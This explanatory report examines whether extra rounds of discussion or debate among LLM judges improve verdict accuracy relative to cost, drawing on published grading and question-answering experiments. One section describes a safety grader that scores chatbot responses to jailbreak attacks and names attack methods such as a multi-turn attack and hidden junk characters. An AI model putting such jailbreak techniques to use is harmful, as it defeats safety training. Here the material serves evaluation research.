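# How many rounds of discussion should a panel of LLM judges have? Accuracy against computational cost

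## What happens when several LLM judges discuss a verdict?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades a piece of work. People use LLM judges to score student essays, check factual claims, flag unsafe content and decide which of two chatbots gave the better answer. A panel is several LLM judges working on the same item, either copies of one model or different models. In the simplest panel, each judge answers alone and the majority vote becomes the verdict. In some other panels, the judges read one another's verdicts and reasons and then judge again, once or many times. Each round of discussion takes more time and money, and since 2023 researchers have been testing whether it also makes the verdict more accurate.

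A verdict can be a score, a label or a choice between two answers to the same question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models label how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Panels usually average scores and vote on labels and choices.

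Researchers usually use LLM judges because there are too many outputs for people to score. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records and needed four scores for each output, or 12,000 in total, far more than its expert physicians could supply. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) independently scored every output, and the paper used the mean of their scores as the result.

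One reason to use three models instead of one is that a single judge has quirks, such as favouring text from its own model family. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families beat one large judge across six datasets, showed less of that favouritism and cost less than a seventh as much. The Condorcet jury theorem gives another reason. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and adding more judges brings that figure closer to 100%.

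LLM judges do not err independently, though. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven families on one panel and found that their errors overlapped so heavily that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Voting also ignores the reasons behind each verdict, and adding more judges does not fix this. If only one of three judges spots the decisive mistake, the other two still outvote it. Discussion is meant to let the judges use one another's reasons.

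### One item, from first verdict to final vote

Suppose someone asks two chatbots how many days lie between 20 February and 5 March 2024. Answer A is just "14 days". Answer B is polite, with line-by-line working that leads to 13. Three judges must pick the better answer.

In round 0, each judge decides without seeing what the others think. Judges 1 and 2 choose B because it includes an explanation. Judge 3 chooses A, noting that 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. The majority verdict at this point is called the initial vote, and here it is wrong, at 2 to 1 for B.

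In round 1, each judge receives the item again, along with the other two verdicts and the reasons for them, and gives a new verdict. Judges 1 and 2 may check the calendar, see that Judge 3 is right, and switch. The panel then votes 3 to 0 for A, and discussion has corrected an error that counting votes could not. But Judge 3 may equally well defer to the other two because they agree, which makes the vote 3 to 0 for B. Both outcomes are unanimous, so the vote alone doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. On a different item, a plausible but mistaken minority could just as easily persuade a correct majority to switch.

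Real systems follow this pattern closely. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) used seven judges from seven providers. From round 1 on, each judge saw its six peers' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. Shu removed the names and shuffled the order so that no judge could defer to a peer it recognised. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the judges read the discussion history and answer again until they all agree or reach a round limit. If they are still split at the limit, the majority wins. *SLMJury* (2026) uses the same scheme with three judges and a limit of five rounds. *JudgePanel* (2026) starts a discussion only if the judges initially disagree, and it sends a deadlock to a separate final judge instead of a vote.

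### Peer discussion and advocate debate

All of these are forms of peer discussion, in which the judges exchange verdicts and reasons and then vote (*JudgePanel* does so until a deadlock). Researchers often call this "debate", but they also use that word for a design in which some models argue for opposing verdicts and someone else decides. This report calls that second design "advocate debate".

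*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a debate to decide whether a chatbot gave harmful help in response to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training. A critic model argues that the response is unsafe, and a defender model offers innocent readings and missing context. After some exchanges, a judge model reads the whole transcript and assigns a risk score from 1 to 10. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) compares two answers in a format closer to a trial. Each answer gets an advocate, a judge scores the arguments, and a jury of models with different personas (a retired ethics professor, a technology entrepreneur) reads the record and votes.

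An extra round of peer discussion lets the voters change their votes, for good reasons or bad, while an extra round of advocate debate gives the judge more argument to read from models assigned to press a case. A peer panel can be compared with its own initial vote at round 0, but a critic and a defender have no initial vote, so the natural comparison is the verdict the judge reaches without debate. Applying a result from one design to the other therefore requires separate evidence.

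### Measuring whether the verdict is right

Accuracy is the share of items on which the final verdict matches a reference label. Some tasks have an objective reference label. For example, Shu asked judges whether each of 600 short programs was correct, and determined the labels by running each program against an extended set of tests.

Most grading has no reference that firm, so researchers use human labels. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 80 open-ended questions. Three people each compared two chatbots' answers to every question, and their majority vote served as the reference. Individually, they matched it 68.8%, 70% and 76.3% of the time, even though their own votes helped set it. On a task like that, a panel with 65% accuracy is not far below an ordinary human grader, and nobody should expect it to approach 100%. Kohli used a more reliable reference, the majority vote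 of 100 annotators per item.

Raw accuracy can also flatter a judge. Suppose 90 of 100 chatbot responses are safe. A judge that stamps "safe" on everything scores 90% and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sides assigned labels at their usual rates but regardless of the item. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

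In a hypothetical set of 100 answer pairs, human graders prefer A in 60 and B in 40, while a panel prefers A in 70 and B in 30. The two agree on 80 pairs, so p_o = 0.80. By chance, both would pick A in 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of cases and B in 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so p_e = 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. For the judge that calls everything safe, p_o and p_e are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

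On the 11,100 human-labelled responses that Lin and colleagues collected, LlamaGuard3-8B, a small model trained specifically to detect unsafe content, had a kappa of −0.0056, which is about the level of agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o, which had no such training but received the grading criteria, reached 0.76.

Some kappa values in this literature measure how closely the judges agree with each other, not how accurate they are. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, reports values from 0.58 to 0.77 between the judges on its panel of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which votes without discussing. Discussion can raise kappa between judges to nearly 1 without making any verdict more correct, so only agreement with human or objective labels counts as accuracy.

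### Where the method came from, and how to count its rounds

The method dates from 2023 and was first used to solve problems. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, using three copies of the then-current GPT-3.5 model, a single copy got 77% right, a majority vote 81% and the debate 85%, each give or take about four points. Later that year, Chan and colleagues applied the idea to grading. Their LLM referees discussed which of two answers was better, and accuracy against human labels rose from 53.8% to 60.0% with GPT-3.5 and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4. Many later systems copied the method, although this evidence for it is thin. On 80 questions, the gains amount to five more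 correct verdicts with GPT-3.5 and two more with GPT-4.

These papers count rounds differently, so comparing them round by round takes some care. In the figures in Du and colleagues' paper, "Round 1" is the independent answers and "Round 2" is the first exchange, but in the text, a round of debate starts only after the initial answers are in. The "two rounds" behind their main results could therefore mean one exchange or two. Chan and colleagues count "discussion turns", the first of which includes the opening opinions. Their referees also speak in sequence by default, so the second referee reads the first one's view before giving a verdict, and only the first speaker is independent.

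From here on, this report counts rounds from zero. Round 0 is the set of independent verdicts, and each later round is one exchange in which each participant reads what others wrote and responds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses the same convention, writing a plain majority vote as a debate with T = 0.

| Source | Before any exchange | First exchange | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
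| Du and colleagues | "Round 1" in the figures | "Round 2" in the figures | subtract one; the text is ambiguous |
| Chan and colleagues | first discussion turn | second discussion turn | subtract one; later speakers not independent |
| Choi and colleagues | T = 0 | T = 1 | none |
| Hu and colleagues | round 0 | round 1 | none |
| Shu | round 0 | round 1 | none |
| Lin and colleagues | 0 rounds (judge decides without debate) | 1 round | none |

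### What one more round has to earn

Let A_t be the panel's accuracy if it votes after round t. The marginal gain of the next round is A_(t+1) − A_t, which equals the share of items on which the round corrects a wrong verdict minus the share on which it turns a right verdict into a wrong one. This gain can be zero even when many judges change their minds.

The gain from each extra round must be weighed against the additional tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), money and waiting time it requires. With three judges, every round adds three calls to a model, and each call must include the other judges' reasons as well as the item being judged.

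In a hypothetical example, a three-judge panel grades 1,000 items, and its initial vote is right on 800. Round 1 of discussion corrects 50 verdicts and spoils 20, raising accuracy from 80% to 83%. This takes 3,000 extra calls, or 100 per additional correct verdict. Round 2 uses at least as much computation as round 1, but it corrects six verdicts and spoils six, so accuracy stays at 83%. Whether round 1 is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does to the user, but round 2 isn't worthwhile however great that harm is.

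This sum starts from A_0, the initial vote, but many published comparisons start somewhere else. Chan and colleagues' headline figures compare a discussing panel with a single judge, so the improvement combines the effect of discussion with the effect of having more than one opinion. Du and colleagues also report the plain vote in their mathematics results, and that vote, taken before any discussion, accounts for half of the eight-point improvement over a single copy. A panel that is going to discuss must produce its round 0 verdicts anyway, and counting them takes almost no extra computation. Discussion therefore has to improve on that vote, and each further round has to improve on the one before, which quickly gets harder if, as most measurements suggest, the gains come early.

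## Does accuracy keep rising when judges discuss with one another?

Accuracy usually does not keep rising for long. When discussion improves a panel's verdicts, most of the gain tends to come in the first few rounds, and on some tasks every later vote is worse than the initial one. The two most detailed experiments, both presented at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, led to opposite conclusions. Hu and colleagues concluded that discussion beats the initial vote, while Choi and colleagues concluded that the vote accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Each group also offered a theorem in support. The first paper mostly tested grading and the second mostly tested question answering, and the disagreement is much smaller when the two tasks are considered separately.

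### Seven judges, up to ten rounds

Hu and colleagues made each panel from seven copies of one model and let the panel discuss each item for up to ten rounds. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. All four were small or cheap by 2025 standards.

Four of the six benchmarks are grading tasks. In JudgeBench and LLMBar, the judges pick the better of two responses, which in LLMBar means the one that follows the instruction more closely. They do the same for answers about images in MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything. The other two are closer to question answering. In TruthfulQA, the judges pick the true answer out of three, and in the BIG-Bench subset, they decide whether a statement about sports is plausible.

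The table gives the accuracy of the initial vote, then the accuracy after discussion, in percent.

| Benchmark | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 54.6 → 56.7 | 59.5 → 59.7 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 66.1 → 68.1 |
| LLMBar | 57.8 → 58.8 | 66.2 → 69.8 | 60.3 → 62.6 | 77.8 → 81.8 |
| MLLM-Judge | 61.6 → 62.8 | 60.9 → 60.4 | no result | 68.0 → 69.3 |
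| JudgeAnything | 85.0 → 85.0 | 68.4 → 67.7 | no result | 83.5 → 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.2 → 41.6 | 62.4 → 58.5 | 53.9 → 55.3 | 72.0 → 74.3 |
| BIG-Bench (sports) | 70.8 → 71.1 | 76.6 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 74.0 | 81.5 → 82.3 |

Discussion was more accurate in 15 of the 22 pairings, less accurate in 6 and equally accurate in 1. The average gain overall is only 0.3 points, because two large losses on the sports statements cancel most of the gains. On the four grading benchmarks alone, discussion was more accurate in 10 pairings, less accurate in 3 and equally accurate in 1, with an average gain of 1.2 points.

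The largest gain was Gemini's on LLMBar, from 77.75% (±2.35) to 81.83% (±2.18). The largest loss was Llama's on BIG-Bench, from 81.80% (±2.39) to 74.00% (±2.72). The paper labels these margins as standard errors, but they look like 95% margins. For example, a 95% margin at 55% accuracy on JudgeBench's 620 pairs is 3.9 points, which is the figure the paper reports. If they are 95% margins, and the two votes are treated as separate samples, only three of the 22 differences are larger than the noise: Gemini's gain on LLMBar and the losses of Llama and Qwen on BIG-Bench. Even the LLMBar gain may be noise, because its margins imply about 1,200 verdicts and the benchmark has only 419 pairs. If the panel judged the same pairs several times, the real uncertainty is greater than the margins show.

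Most of the individual results are therefore weak evidence, but the pattern across them is more informative. Gemini's accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average, and Gemma's rose on five and was unchanged on the sixth. Qwen's accuracy fell on four benchmarks and Llama's on two. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma is the smallest of the three open models.

Hu and colleagues suggest that discussion helps on complex tasks where the judges start out divided, and adds little on simple ones where they already agree. That would explain a gain near zero on the sports statements, but not the loss of almost eight points, which requires many correct majorities to switch to the wrong answer.

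### When the gain arrives

For Gemini, the paper also gives accuracy after three rounds, which is enough for a rough curve.

| Benchmark | Initial vote | After 3 rounds | After up to 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 66.1 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| LLMBar | 77.8 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| MLLM-Judge | 68.0 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 83.5 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| BIG-Bench (sports) | 81.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
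| Average | 74.8 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

The first three rounds of discussion raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, a little under half a point per round. Up to seven more rounds added another 0.7 points, about a tenth of a point per round, or a net gain of about one correct verdict per 1,000 items. MLLM-Judge and the sports statements were exceptions, with nearly all of their gain coming after round 3, but those gains were around one point and could easily be noise. There are no measurements for rounds 1 and 2, so a single round may account for most of the early gain.

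Panels that lost accuracy did not recover it with more discussion. The Llama panel's accuracy on the sports statements was 81.8% in the initial vote, 73.7% after round 7 and 74.0% after all ten rounds. Hu and colleagues also recorded accuracy for all 22 pairings at the round where their stopping rule would have ended the discussion, which was between round 2 and round 8. Continuing to the ten-round limit never lowered accuracy and raised it by at most about one point.

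Accuracy levels off because the judges come to agree. On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges per item was spread widely between zero and seven at round 0, but by round 2 either all seven judges were right or all seven were wrong on most items. The other benchmarks converged in a similar way. Hu and colleagues measured the speed of convergence with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (here, the distribution of judges' accuracy before and after a round). A value of 0 means the distribution did not change. On JudgeBench the statistic started between 0.25 and 0.45 in round 1, and on most benchmarks it fell below 0.05 within two to seven rounds.

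This convergence hides disagreement even when accuracy holds steady. If a panel splits 4 to 3 at round 0 and votes 7 to 0 two rounds later, a user who sees only the final vote can't tell that the item was contentious. Anyone who runs a discussing panel should therefore keep the round 0 votes.

### Five participants and an initial vote that is hard to beat

Choi and colleagues ran two, three or five rounds of discussion among five copies of one model, each of which saw all the others' answers. Six of the seven benchmarks test question answering: arithmetic, grade-school maths problems, professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The seventh, HH-RLHF, consists of preference labels and is the only one that resembles judging. Each benchmark has between 100 and 300 questions.

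In the table below, the rows without arithmetic are new averages of the paper's benchmark scores.

| Accuracy (%) | Initial vote | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without arithmetic | 69.7 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 64.7 |
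| Qwen2.5-7B, preference labels only | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference labels only | 49.7 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 52.7 |

Accuracy fell overall for both models and kept falling as the rounds went on. After three rounds, the five-member Qwen panel had lost its initial advantage and was less accurate than a single copy answering alone (72.1%).

Most of Qwen's early drop in accuracy comes from the arithmetic benchmark. On its 100 questions, the initial vote was right 99% of the time, and the vote after two rounds 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen's average accuracy is about the same after two rounds as at the start, and declines only after that. Llama's average falls with or without arithmetic.

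Much of the harm seems to come at the first exchange, judging by the accuracy of individual participants. A single copy of Qwen solved 87.1% of the grade-school maths problems, while the average participant solved 77.4% after round 1 and 72.7% after round 2. Rounds 3 to 5 made almost no difference. On medicine and common sense, however, the average participant ended up slightly more accurate than a single copy.

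Choi and colleagues also tried two other ways of connecting the Qwen copies. When each copy saw only some of the others' answers, average accuracy was 73.3% after two rounds, 72.2% after three and 71.6% after five. When a central model merged the answers in each round, average accuracy was 65.5%, 66.1% and 66.7% after the same numbers of rounds. On average, neither design was more accurate than the initial vote.

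With a larger model, discussion lowered accuracy only slightly, but it never raised it, so there was no reason to hold one. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on the maths problems by initial vote and 94.0%, 93.7% and 93.7% after two, three and five rounds. On passage continuation, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.3%, 86.0% and 86.0% after the same numbers of rounds. These drops amount to one or two questions out of 300.

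Discussion made panels with mixed personas slightly more accurate on medicine but much less accurate on maths. Qwen2.5-7B played every persona (a doctor, a programmer, a mathematician and so on), so these experiments did not test panels of different models. On medicine, two rounds raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.2%, or five more correct answers out of 272. On maths, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.3% after two rounds and 74.3% after five.

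Another test in the paper makes older results harder to trust. To score a free-text response, a program has to find the final answer in it, and programs sometimes miss correct answers. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 study, Qwen2.5-7B's initial vote scored 67.0% on the maths problems and two rounds of discussion scored 75.3%. When Choi and colleagues instead told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and discussion scored 88.7%. Changing the extraction method turned an 8.3-point gain from discussion into a 5.3-point loss, so some of the improvement that early papers credited to discussion may have come from tidier formatting.

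### The preference labels

HH-RLHF is a set of response pairs in which human annotators marked one response as more helpful or less harmful. Choi and colleagues drew 300 pairs, shuffled the order within each pair, and had the models choose between them. Five rounds of discussion raised accuracy slightly, from 48.7% to 50.7% for the Qwen panel and from 49.7% to 52.7% for the Llama panel.

The two improvements are weak evidence that discussion raises accuracy. They amount to six and nine verdicts out of 300, or two and three percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is nearly six points either way. More importantly, the judges picked the response the annotators preferred about as often as a coin toss would (50%), so the panel had almost no knowledge to share through discussion.

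A panel of three GPT-4 judges did a little better than chance on the same kind of labels, and discussion did not help it. Its initial vote scored 56.1%, and rounds 1, 2 and 3 scored 55.8%, 55.8% and 54.6%. The decline is as small as the earlier gains, so discussion seems to have had no measurable effect on preference labels in any of the three panels. Hu and colleagues' JudgeBench and LLMBar results are better evidence about grading, because the panels there mostly started above chance.

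### Other tests on labels and grades

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy at every round from 1 to 5 on a labelling task that resembles grading against a rubric. Two models read a short story set in a particular country, along with the relevant rule of etiquette, and decide whether the behaviour in the story is acceptable (yes, no or neither). They exchange feedback and decide again. If they still disagree at the end, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, reads the discussion and chooses the label. Two judges can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, so the natural baseline is each model's accuracy on its own.

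| Accuracy (%) | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.9 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Final label | none | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

The first exchange raised Gemma's accuracy by 7.8 points, and the next four together raised it by 1.4. Llama gained 2.8 points and then lost them. Ki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to loops in which the discussion stopped progressing. The final label was most accurate after round 1, but the five values differ by at most 1.2 points, which is less than the margin of error of around 1.6 points for about 2,600 stories. All five are also close to the 79.2% that Gemma-2-27B scored alone, so a user who already had that larger model would have gained almost nothing from the discussion.

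Some of the first-round gain probably comes from answering a second time. When Gemma-2-9B reviewed its own answer without seeing any others, its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.5%, and it reached 74.6% after three such reviews. Llama reached 68.9% after three reviews, higher than in any round of discussion. A rise between round 0 and round 1 therefore doesn't prove that the judges benefited from seeing one another's answers.

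The oldest grading experiment, by Chan and colleagues, provides little evidence on whether accuracy keeps rising with more rounds, because its main results came from two referees and a single round. Besides comparing answers, the referees rated chatbot replies in 60 dialogues, and their ratings were scored by rank correlation with human ratings (1 is a perfect match in ordering, 0 is none). Using two referees instead of a single judge raised the average correlation across qualities from 0.658 to 0.684 with GPT-4 and from 0.544 to 0.552 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's correlation rose from 0.532 to 0.630 on naturalness but fell from 0.774 to 0.722 on groundedness. When both referees had the same role description, the benefit over a single judge largely disappeared.

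Chan and colleagues also varied the number of turns, using GPT-3.5 on their 80 pairs of answers. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a test of this size could not show how many turns give the highest accuracy.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 Chat, the most recent model in any of these grading tests. Three copies of the model, assigned the roles of skeptic, advocate for the claim and domain expert, held one round of discussion to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Across six benchmarks with 1,950 examples, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. The panel was reliably more accurate on two benchmarks and reliably less accurate on one, and the results on the other three were inconclusive.

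The single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of discussion. When Ji replaced it with a reasoning model on the benchmark with the largest gain, the difference fell from +8.5 points to −1.3.

Ji also measured how much new content the judges added after reading one another. The typical second argument differed in meaning from what the panel had already written by only 0.068, on a scale where 0 means identical. Ji concludes that the exchange mostly changed how strict the judges were and added little new reasoning. That fits the early flattening in the older models, because the judges would have even less new material to work with in a further round.

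The second measurement favours discussion more. On WiCE, a benchmark of claims from Wikipedia, the panel scored 83.6% when the judges could see the full history of the previous round and 78.8% when they could not. Both conditions used the same model, so this 4.8-point difference is better evidence that a first exchange helps than any of the comparisons with GPT-5 mini. It is still only one comparison on one benchmark, and it does not show whether a second or third exchange helps.

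### How far question answering informs grading

More papers have tested the number of rounds on tasks other than grading, and most found that accuracy levels off or falls as rounds are added. *L-MAD* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on legal reasoning with one to five rounds, and accuracy fell with more rounds. The paper attributes this to the models criticising sound arguments until they abandon them, though the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm that. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy fluctuated or levelled off across rounds, and on competition mathematics it declined slightly after the first few.

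*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three rounds of debate with the initial vote and with a control in which models reflected instead of debating. Debate with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models brought limited gains in accuracy and produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did. The paper also followed questions on which participants initially disagreed for twelve rounds, and found that the three participants' votes became less and less independent.

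*When Order Matters* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for a somewhat longer discussion. Three models spoke in turn, and accuracy on 50 graduate-level science questions rose mainly between rounds 1 and 4, then levelled off. If round 1 was the opening pass, as is usual when models take turns, the gain ended at round 3 in this report's numbering. This was a small pilot to choose a round limit, but it did measure how accuracy changed between rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead gave its judges three rounds of deliberation to match the three turns in its debate phase.

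Models agree quickly on easy questions and argue longer about hard ones, so comparing short debates with long ones doesn't show whether extra rounds improve accuracy. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 24.3% of debates ended after one round, and the paper's figures imply that about 90% of those reached the right answer, compared with about 45% of the longer debates. This gap would appear even if every extra round helped. Only comparing the same questions at different rounds, as the tables above do, can separate the effect of discussion from the difficulty of the question.

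These results apply only partly to grading, because the initial vote is much more accurate on some kinds of question than on others. In Choi and colleagues' arithmetic test, a single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time, and the vote of five was right 99% of the time. Voting works so well there because the wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, while the right answers are all the same. This leaves so few errors to correct that discussion can do little except lower accuracy. When judges choose between A and B, however, all the wrong votes go to the same label. On LLMBar, the vote of seven Gemini judges scored only 1.1 points higher than a single judge, which left plenty of errors for discussion to correct.

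The large losses in question answering therefore probably overstate how much accuracy a panel choosing between two labels risks losing in a first round. The timing of changes in accuracy carries over better to grading, because it depends on how quickly participants come to agree, which takes only a few rounds on both kinds of task. The question-answering curves give no reason to expect a fourth or fifth round of grading to add more than the tenth of a point per round that Hu and colleagues found with Gemini.

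## Do more rounds help when advocates argue before an LLM judge?

When a critic and a defender argue before a judge, the first exchange can make the verdict much more accurate, but later exchanges usually add little. The most detailed measurements come from the safety grader that Lin and colleagues published in November 2025. It improved up to round 3, but about three-quarters of the gain came in round 1. Experiments with other models suggest that some judges don't benefit even from the first exchange, and that weak judges can get worse as a debate goes on.

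### How the safety grader reaches a score

The grader first checks for refusals. A response under 20 characters immediately scores 1 (completely safe), and a short response containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot" also counts as safe. A model then screens the remaining responses for less obvious refusals.

Next, the grader prepares the case for debate. It removes text that the response copied from the request and can also strip the junk characters that some jailbreaks use to hide harmful content. A model then picks the five safety aspects that matter most for this case, and the critic, defender and judge all work from them. Lin and colleagues added this step because small models tend to drift off topic or forget earlier points in a long exchange.

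The critic and the defender then argue over the response, and each proposes a risk level. Suppose the response is a short story in which a character picks a lock. The critic might argue that the steps would open a real lock, and the defender might reply that the story never names the tool. In the next round, the critic could quote a line that does name it.

Finally, the judge scores the response from 1 to 10, and the grader converts this score into a five-level risk label and a yes-or-no label for whether the jailbreak worked.

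The debate ends before the round limit if the critic and the defender give the same risk level, a new turn largely repeats an earlier one, or the debate goes directly to a clear verdict.

### The human labels

To test the grader, Lin and colleagues built HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 chatbot responses with human safety scores. The responses come from 11 chatbot configurations, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, and each responds to one of 100 harmful requests. Some requests are plain and others use one of 11 jailbreak methods. Plain requests succeeded 4.9% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the most effective method, a multi-turn attack called Actor.

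One person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model each scored every response from 1 to 10. If the highest and lowest scores were more than two points apart, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores. People therefore assigned every final label, but the procedure may slightly favour GPT-4o as a judge, because a human mistake would be reviewed if GPT-4o's score was clearly different but not if both models made the same mistake.

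### Agreement with the labels after zero to five rounds

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Costs are in units of $0.0001 per response, at prices from July and August 2025. The changes in kappa come from the unrounded values.

| Round limit | Kappa | Marginal gain | Cost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no debate) | 0.571 | | 1.24 | |
| 1 | 0.696 | +0.125 | 2.87 | +1.63 |
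| 2 | 0.714 | +0.019 | 3.60 | +0.73 |
| 3 | 0.733 | +0.019 | 4.13 | +0.53 |
| 4 | 0.726 | −0.007 | 4.36 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 0.722 | −0.004 | 4.66 | +0.30 |

Round 1 accounts for 77% of the improvement from no debate to the peak at round 3. If about 29% of the responses are harmful, the average success rate across the attack methods, the first round corrects a net five labels per 100 responses, and rounds 2 and 3 each correct fewer than one.

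Lin and colleagues report no error margins. A rough calculation with the same 29% gives a 95% margin of about 0.014 on each kappa. The real margin is probably wider, because the responses all come from the same 100 requests. The gain from round 1 is far too large to be noise. The gains from rounds 2 and 3 are less certain individually, but their combined gain is probably real. The declines in rounds 4 and 5 are small and could be chance, so they are weak evidence for the paper's explanation that errors build up in longer debates.

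Each further round gives the models a longer transcript to read, so it should cost more than the one before. But the added cost falls from 1.63 to 0.23 by round 4, probably because early stopping has ended most debates by then. Raising the limit from three rounds to five therefore affects only a minority of responses, mostly ones on which the critic and the defender still disagree. The table doesn't show what would happen if every debate had to run for five rounds.

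The choice of safety aspects matters much less than the debate. Without the choice of aspects, the three-round grader still reached a kappa of 0.724. When Lin and colleagues removed the debate, the aspects, the cleaning and the refusal screen all together, kappa fell to 0.520.

A single GPT-4o judge, with no debate, reached 0.759 at a cost of 9.03. The three-round Qwen3-14B grader came within 0.026 of that score at 46% of the cost, or about $4.60 instead of $10 for the full set of 11,100 responses. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper came out, so this comparison is weak evidence of how a debate among small models would fare against a current judge. The round-by-round results also cover only Qwen3-14B. The same grader reached 0.644 with Qwen3-4B and 0.653 with Qwen3-8B, but the round at which those smaller models' scores peak was not measured.

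### Weaker judges got worse in longer debates

An older experiment also found that the benefit came in the early rounds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater had to argue for one, using quotations that a program checked against the story. With the standard three rounds, LLM judges chose the right answer up to 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the answers.

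Khan and colleagues then tested debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters. LLM judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after round 2.

The first of these rounds contains only opening speeches, which the debaters write without seeing each other's. The best results came after zero or one exchange in which each side had read the other, and the standard format has two. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds to give each debater time to criticise and then defend, and to give human judges two chances to ask questions. Later researchers who copy the three-round format shouldn't assume it is the most accurate length for LLM judges.

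Debaters often missed the opportunity to give the judge a new quotation in every speech, which might have made more rounds helpful because the judge couldn't read the story. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Debaters also commonly repeated old quotations instead of finding new ones.

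The paper suggests that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on. But in another of its analyses, GPT-4-Turbo rated that debater's arguments as less convincing in later rounds. Both could be true if the debater becomes more persuasive only to weaker judges, but the paper doesn't test this.

Accuracy did rise with more rounds in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, and they suspect that asking questions made the judge less willing to go along with the adviser. But consultancy had more room to improve, since the LLM judge's accuracy after three rounds was only 54%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing.

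### Which judges benefit from a critic

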